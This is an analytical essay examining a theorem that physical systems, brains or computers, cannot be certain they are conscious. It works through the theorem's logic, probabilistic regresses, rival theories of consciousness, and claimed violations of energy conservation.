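Reason could assume less, because M needs the rule only for W(p) → p. M can show that this is not a theorem by describing a case in which W(p) is true and p is false, which any competent reasoner can do. The premise that M can follow the proof is therefore safe, provided that Reason gives up the general rule and argues case by case. M then learns only that its error is not a formal contradiction, which it could have accepted from the start.

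In a footnote to the preprint, Reason says that a fully formal proof would need set theory, and she includes its axioms in the restricted axiomatisation. This creates a further difficulty. An inconsistent set of axioms proves every sentence, so showing that these axioms fail to prove some sentence also shows that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, M cannot prove their consistency from the axioms themselves unless they are inconsistent. M therefore could not even establish from its permitted axioms that W(p) → p is unprovable. Reason could let M assume that set theory is consistent, or keep set theory out of M's own logic, but either repair would change the proof she describes.

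### Confidence short of certainty

In 2019 Reason said that her argument did not stop a physical system from being reasonably certain that it is conscious. The preprint takes this back. She defines a new proposition:

q: It is possible to establish that p is at least k likely to be true, for a chosen k from 0 to 1.

She argues that M cannot establish q either, because q is also an empirical proposition. M therefore cannot have any quantifiable degree of confidence in p without assumptions that physicalism forbids.

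If this were right, her case against physicalism would be much stronger, because she would no longer need the disputed premise that people are absolutely certain of being conscious. She would need only the premise that people sometimes have good grounds for thinking something probable, such as that the kettle is still hot, which few physicalists would deny.

The claim is false for k = 0, which Reason's definition allows. Every probability is at least 0, so M can know without evidence that p's probability is at least 0. Reason can easily exclude this case, but the step from q back to p is harder to repair. At most, the theorem shows that M cannot be certain that p has a probability of at least 90 per cent. M can still be 90 per cent confident of p, just as a weather forecaster can put the chance of rain at 70 per cent without being certain that the figure is right. The possibility of error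 also doesn't determine how likely error is. It is logically possible for a fair coin to land heads a hundred times in a row, but that is no reason to expect it.

Reason might appeal to the regress and argue that a probability resting on an endless series of probabilities establishes nothing. Philosophers have long disputed this. C. I. Lewis held that any statement of probability presupposes a certainty, and Hans Reichenbach disagreed. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, side with Reichenbach and work out the mathematics of such chains.

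Take an endless series of propositions A<sub>0</sub>, A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which supports the one before it. Suppose that each has a probability of 0.99 if the next one is true and 0.04 if it is false. Then

P(A<sub>0</sub>) = 0.99 × P(A<sub>1</sub>) + 0.04 × (1 − P(A<sub>1</sub>)) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(A<sub>1</sub>)

The same equation connects A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The table shows the probability of A<sub>0</sub> when the chain stops after a given number of links at a proposition that is certainly true or certainly false.

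| Links in the chain | P(A<sub>0</sub>) if the last proposition is true | P(A<sub>0</sub>) if the last proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.321 |
| 50 | 0.815 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.795 |

Each extra link multiplies the influence of the last proposition by 0.95, so that influence approaches zero as the chain grows. The endless chain has no last proposition, and the probability of A<sub>0</sub> is the number x that satisfies x = 0.04 + 0.95x, which is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. A<sub>0</sub> therefore has a definite and fairly high probability, although nothing in the series is certain.

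The answer is above 0 because each proposition has a 0.04 chance of being true when its support is false. Repeatedly multiplying 0.99 by itself gives a number that shrinks towards 0, but that calculation omits this chance. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the shrinking influence of the end of the chain "fading foundations", and find that the vast majority of probabilistic regresses are harmless in this way.

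Their result does not answer the regress objection to self-certainty. If each proposition is certain when the next is true and impossible when the next is false, the equation reduces to P(A<sub>0</sub>) = P(A<sub>1</sub>), and the influence of the last proposition never fades. An endless chain of this kind leaves the probability of A<sub>0</sub> undetermined. A regress may therefore rule out certainty without undermining ordinary confidence, as Reason concluded in 2019.

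She would probably reply that somebody has to find out the figures 0.99 and 0.04. They are empirical claims about how M's processes behave, and M can only measure them with more processes. M doesn't need exact figures, though. If it knows only that the first is between 0.95 and 0.99 at every link, and the second between 0.02 and 0.04, the endless chain still gives A<sub>0</sub> a probability between about 0.29 and 0.80. But M does need some limits on the figures, and Reason can ask how M knows them.

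With this reply, the trouble now comes from the demand that M establish every figure before using it, rather than from the length of the chain. Reason's Condition 1 imposes such a demand on absolute certainty by forbidding further assumptions, but ordinary confidence has never had to meet it. A doctor who relies on the published error rate of a blood test has good grounds for a diagnosis even though she has not audited the laboratory, and the same would be true if she had an immaterial soul.

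## What would follow for humans, computers and physics

Suppose that someone repairs the proofs and the theorem holds. These three claims then cannot all be true:

1. Humans reason soundly.
2. Humans are self-certain.
3. Human minds are physical.

The theorem leaves open which of them is false. Reason gives up the third, but a physicalist could give up the second instead.

### Giving up sound reasoning

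The 2016 proof covers only "honest" systems, whose reasoning has no built-in bias. If human brains are not honest, the theorem does not apply to them, and people might be certain that they are conscious because of a flaw in their reasoning. But Reason thinks this relies too much on coincidence, because the flaw would have to produce the right answer reliably through a series of lucky accidents, and nobody could be certain of having exactly the right flaw.

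Evolution might have produced the flaw, though, by favouring animals that waste no time doubting whether they are awake. Such a bias could affect this one question without affecting arithmetic. But this would explain only why people *feel* certain. An unshakeable conviction may still be false, so it does not meet Reason's Condition 1. Someone who gives up claim 1 in this way therefore also gives up claim 2.

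Giving up claim 1 also weakens the case for the theorem, because people have to judge whether its proof is valid. If they reason badly about certainty in particular, they have less reason to trust a proof about it.

### Giving up self-certainty

Reason concedes that no theoretical argument can show that people are self-certain. She tries instead to show how much people would have to give up if they denied it. In 2016 she wrote that purely physical humans could not be certain of "I am reading this article", or even of "I believe I am reading this article". She added that a version of the argument would stop them from being certain even of their own existence. That is her most striking example, but "I exist" is an exception to the theorem, because anything that gives that answer is right. Doubt about "I am reading this article" is easy to accept, because most people will admit that they cannot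 be absolutely certain they are not dreaming.

Consciousness itself is a harder case, and here Reason relies on self-certainty being a modest claim. In her 2018 article, she points out that the theorem would stop a physical system from being certain even that it has the *illusion* of consciousness. She expects few people to accept that about themselves.

Illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, hold that experiences lack the private qualities they seem to have, such as the felt redness of red, and that introspection misleads people about this. An illusionist can agree that people have this illusion but deny that they are absolutely certain of having it, because their evidence for it comes from introspection, which on this view has already misled them.

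"Illusion" is also ambiguous. If the illusion of being conscious is itself a felt experience, an illusionist will deny that anyone has it. If it is only a mistaken judgement, a system that sincerely judges "I seem to be conscious" nearly makes that judgement true by making it. "I have at least the illusion of being conscious" would then resemble "I exist", and a physical system might be certain of it. The weaker wording therefore makes claim 2 easier to believe but the theorem's application less clear.

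Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, argues that people often misjudge their own current experience, even when they attend to it carefully. For example, people tend to think that they see most of a scene sharply, although only a small area at the centre of vision is sharp. Such mistakes don't refute self-certainty, because under Condition 2 a person can be wrong about every feature of an experience and still be right that there is one. But they do mean that self-certainty can't be defended by claiming that people have perfect access to their own minds. They also show that feeling certain is weak evidence of being right.

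### Giving up physicalism

According to Closer To Truth, Reason's 2024 paper presents the conflict as one between objectivity, self-awareness and rationality. Objectivity here means that all mental states supervene on processes that outside observers could detect. The argument requires only that objectivity *might* be true, because a thinker who cannot rule it out also cannot rule out that a faulty physical process produced its answer.

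The paper tests four theories of consciousness against this result. Closer To Truth lists all four among those ruled out in their current form, but the abstract of *The 'No-Supervenience' Theorem and its Implications for Theories of Consciousness* makes an exception for Chalmers' property dualism, which survives only if humans "behave irrationally".

Chalmers holds that experience is a further feature of the world, which physical facts do not logically guarantee. *Wise incomprehension*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, explains that he reluctantly accepts that people's experiences play no part in causing their statements about having them. If so, the brain produces the words "I am certainly conscious" through physical processes that, by the theorem, cannot support them. This is presumably the irrationality that Reason has in mind. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the experience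 is part of the person's evidence even though it does not cause the words. The belief would then be reasonable, although it would be odd that the words matched it.

Reason rules out the other three outright. Max Velmans, in his "reflexive monism", treats an experience and the matching brain activity as two views of one process, from inside and from outside. If every difference in the inside view also appears in the outside view, his theory includes objectivity and the theorem applies. Galen Strawson's "realistic monism" is a form of panpsychism, on which experience is part of the nature of matter. Strawson could avoid the theorem's conclusion by denying that what observers can detect about matter determines its whole nature. Frankish's view is ruled out only if he also accepts that people are self-certain, which an illusionist has little reason to do.

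Christian List's argument is one of the three that Reason calls "similar, though inequivalent" to hers. List also concludes that some facts about consciousness do not supervene on physical facts, but he does not start from certainty. He argues that all physical facts are facts that anyone could state from outside, and that facts about how things are from a person's own point of view do not supervene on such facts. A physicalist who denies self-certainty therefore still has to answer List's argument.

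### What the theorem leaves open for computers

A computer could be conscious without being certain of it. Reason reads even Caplain's argument as showing only that no computing machine can be certain that it is conscious by "using purely computational processes". She says the same of brains. Yet she holds that people are certain they are conscious, so on her view something non-physical must supply the certainty.

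The theorem therefore applies equally to brains and computers. Either might be conscious without being certain of it, and something non-physical might accompany either and be certain of its own consciousness. Anyone who concludes that people can be certain they are conscious but computers cannot has to explain why such a thing would accompany only brains. Caplain allowed that consciousness might emerge in connection with a machine.

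In 2019 Reason set aside the machine programmed to answer YES to "Are you certainly conscious?" because it does not reason as humans do. This protects the theorem, but if a machine can say YES without being certain, a person's YES does not prove certainty either. A machine might also reason exactly as humans do except for a fixed answer to this one question. Reason would still exclude it by definition, but she would then need to show that humans are not like that.

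In 2018 Reason gave a better reply. A system with humanlike reasoning can work out that it may contain such a program. It then cannot treat its own YES as proof, because the program would have produced the same answer. This explains why the machine's YES is worthless to the machine itself, but like the rest of the regress, it depends on the checking premise. It also shows that her definition of self-certainty cannot rest on behaviour alone. In 2019 she explained the capacity as giving "the answer YES", which the programmed machine also does. The definition therefore depends on her other phrase, "verify with absolute certainty", and nobody can tell from a system's answer whether it has done that.

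C.-E. Kim, also on Reason's list, argues that a system cannot both lack consciousness and make a valid judgement about its own conscious state, so "I am not conscious" can never be a valid report. Both this argument and Reason's, which limits what a machine can affirm about itself, make a machine's own statements poor evidence, and neither settles whether the machine is conscious.

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig have a separate no-go theorem about consciousness itself. They assume that consciousness is dynamically relevant, meaning roughly that it affects how a system's states change over time. Engineers design and test computer chips to ensure that nothing makes them deviate from specified computational steps. If consciousness would have to appear as such a deviation, these chips suppress it, and an AI system running on them is not conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig do not claim to have shown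 that consciousness is dynamically relevant.

Unlike Reason's theorem, theirs separates chips from brains, because nobody designed neurons to meet a specification. Reason's claim about energy connects the two theorems. She thinks that self-certainty makes the human brain deviate from the course it would follow under physical law. A chip that always kept to its specification could not deviate in this way, so it could not have that kind of self-certainty even with a non-physical companion.

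### From certainty to a violation of physical law

Gao, the third author on Reason's list, asks in the title of a 2024 preprint whether the conscious mind obeys the laws of physics. Reason had answered no in 2016. Her inference runs as follows:

1. A physical system with humanlike reasoning cannot conclude that it is certainly conscious.
2. A person who considers the question does conclude this.
3. So either the person's mental processes part company with the brain, or they force the brain to do something that physical law would not have made it do.
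4. In the second case, the brain violates the conservation of energy.

Reason calls the violation χ (chi), from a Greek word for a cleft or gap. She predicts that it should be detectable in people's brains when they consider Argument A and then decide whether they are conscious.

She mentions both possibilities in step 3 but derives χ only from the second. Under the first, a person could be certain while their brain behaved as physics predicts, and no instrument would detect anything unusual. Chalmers' theory has this form. Reason and Shah try to exclude it in their 2021 paper. According to Closer To Truth, they argue that a conscious brain can affect recording devices and that no physical theory can describe it completely.

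But a recording device picks up only the sound of the word "yes", and a brain can produce that sound without being certain of anything. The theorem rules out certainty in a physical system, not the nerve signals that move the lips and tongue. Physical law would lead a brain to answer "I cannot be certain" only if the brain followed Argument A, found no fault in it and reported the result honestly. Someone who rejects a step of the argument will say "yes", and ordinary physical causes can make a brain reject a step, whether or not the step is valid. So the recorded answer is not evidence that anything has broken a physical law.

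### Whether the violation would involve energy

Even if the mind did push the brain off its physical course, step 4 would need a further argument. For example, an unexplained sideways force could turn a 1 kg ball rolling east across a smooth table at 2 metres per second so that it rolls north at the same speed. The change in the direction of its momentum would break the usual laws, but its kinetic energy would stay at ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 joules.

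Modern physics gives Reason more support than this example suggests. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that conservation laws go together with symmetries. Energy conservation goes with laws that are the same at all times, and momentum conservation with laws that are the same in all places. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, apply this to minds. A non-physical mind would presumably act on a brain only at some times and in some places. This would break both symmetries, so neither energy nor momentum would be conserved where the mind acted.

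They illustrate this with a simple field, φ, which has one value at each time t and each point x on a line. Its equations contain a number k that is normally constant, and they let the mind change k. The energy at a point then obeys

rate of change of energy + net outflow of energy = ½φ² × (rate of change of k)

If k stays constant, the right-hand side is zero, and the energy at a point changes only by flowing in or out. If φ is 2 and k is rising at a rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2, so energy is created at a rate of 0.2. This is an objection to the philosopher E. J. Lowe's proposal that a mind could act on the body by altering physical constants while leaving energy conserved.

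The result assumes that the mind's influence enters physics through a Lagrangian, the formula from which physicists derive a field's equations of motion. The sideways force on the ball was stipulated without one. The result also assumes classical physics. Cucu and Pitts think that a quantum account of mental influence might conserve energy, and Reason and Shah themselves suggest that the uncertainty relation between energy and time may provide a loophole. So step 4 is sound for a mind that acts on classical fields through a Lagrangian, but not for every departure from physical law.

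Philosophers have more often used energy conservation against dualism, arguing that minds cannot act on brains because energy is always conserved. Cucu and Pitts object that physics supports energy conservation only where no mind is acting, so a dualist can accept violations in brains while expecting none in refrigerators. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) also concludes that the traditional argument fails, because conservation laws hold only if the corresponding symmetries do. Physics therefore does not make Reason's conclusion absurd, but she still needs evidence that the violation occurs.

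### How quantum mechanics might hide it

Reason's 2016 paper describes one way χ might never appear. In quantum mechanics a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but people only ever observe one of them. On the "single-mind Q" interpretation, which is already a form of dualism, the superposition never goes away physically. People experience a single outcome because a purely mental property, Q, always has a definite value.

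Suppose that a person's brain is in a superposition of many arrangements of neurons, all consistent with everything observed so far. In some, the neurons reason fully as humans do. In others, one group of cells does nothing except produce "yes" when the question "Am I conscious?" comes up. When the person becomes certain of being conscious, the experience selects an arrangement that fits it. By the theorem, this arrangement cannot reason fully, so it is one with the "yes" cells. Those cells obey ordinary physical law, and χ does not occur.

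Reason compares this to an oracle that seems to know everything. If the oracle knew in advance which questions people would ask, it would need only the answers to those questions. Similarly, a brain could seem to reason perfectly if it dealt correctly with just the situations that arose in its owner's life. This appearance is harder to maintain over the whole of human evolution, because brains have had to deal with many more situations.

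She sees two further difficulties. First, quantum outcomes normally occur at random, with fixed probabilities, but here the experience always selects the rare brains with "yes" cells. A visitor from another planet, whose mind played no part in the selection, would find it strange that such unlikely brains were common on Earth. Reason could avoid this by supposing that all minds in the universe are linked, perhaps since its early history. Second, neuroscientists might study a brain so thoroughly beforehand that they ruled out every arrangement with "yes" cells. None would then be left to select, so χ should appear after all.

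The "yes" cells do not depend on quantum mechanics. A brain that evolved with them would still answer "yes" under classical physics, without violating any law. Quantum selection explains only why the brain's answer would match what the person is certain of. The cells Reason describes are therefore a counterexample to her own step from "people say yes" to χ.

### Looking for χ

No one appears to have tried to measure χ. In 2016 Reason left detecting it to future work, and in 2019 she placed it outside the scope of her paper, though she describes χ in both papers as detectable in principle. In 2018 she called it "a clear empirical prediction" and offered it as the way to find out whether humans are self-certain.

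An experimenter would first need a better definition of χ, which Reason defined in 2019 as the difference between the energy liberated in a system and the energy it dissipates. Suppose that in one second a brain releases 20 joules from its fuel, gives off 19.5 joules as heat and uses the other half joule to move ions across cell membranes. Reason's χ is then 0.5 joules, but no energy has appeared or vanished, because the brain has stored the difference. The test has to compare the change in the brain's total energy with the energy that flows in and out, which is how Cucu and Pitts state the conservation law for a brain.

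Reason also doesn't predict how large the effect would be. A human brain uses roughly 20 joules a second, and the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature is about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If the mind needed to disturb only one molecule by that amount, the experimenter would have to detect a change of one part in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Cucu and Pitts doubt that measuring energy is ever the best way to look for a soul's influence. They suggest looking instead for a gap in the chain of physical causes that leads to an action, and Cucu thinks neuroscience probably contains one.

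Neither result would be conclusive. If the experimenter found no violation, people might lack self-certainty, the effect might be too small to detect, or one of the quantum loopholes might mask it. A violation might come from minds moving bodies in general rather than from certainty. Some physicists also accept small violations of energy conservation in their theories of quantum collapse, without involving minds. To support Reason, the violation would have to appear when people decide that they are conscious but not when they consider other questions of similar difficulty.

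Reason says that χ could have no physical explanation even in principle, but that scientists could still study it by specifying exactly what it does and when. Alan Turing did this with his "oracle", an imaginary device that supplies answers no computer can work out. Nobody can yet say exactly what χ does in a real brain, or when, because its size and location are unknown.

### The link to Lucas and Penrose

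Reason also links her theorem to the Lucas–Penrose thesis, that no formal system captures all of human reasoning. Supporters of the thesis argue from Gödel's theorem, which she does not use, and in 2018 she called the similarity between the two arguments "more apparent than real". She still holds that her theorem, together with human self-certainty, would be an "independent confirmation" of the thesis. This is because, according to her 2019 paper, if people are self-certain, they cannot achieve this by any effective procedure, meaning any method that someone could follow by rote.

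This does not establish the Lucas–Penrose thesis, because the theorem is about physical objects, not formal systems. Suppose a person has an immaterial soul that is directly aware of its own experience, but does all their logic and mathematics by rules a computer could follow. This person would be self-certain, as Reason believes people are, and a formal system could still prove everything they can prove. Their certainty would come from the soul's awareness, not from a proof. To reach the thesis, Reason would have to count being certain of an experience as reasoning that a formal system ought to reproduce. But a formal system can easily contain the sentence "I am conscious" as an axiom. It does lack the experience, but Lucas and Penrose were arguing about what people can prove.
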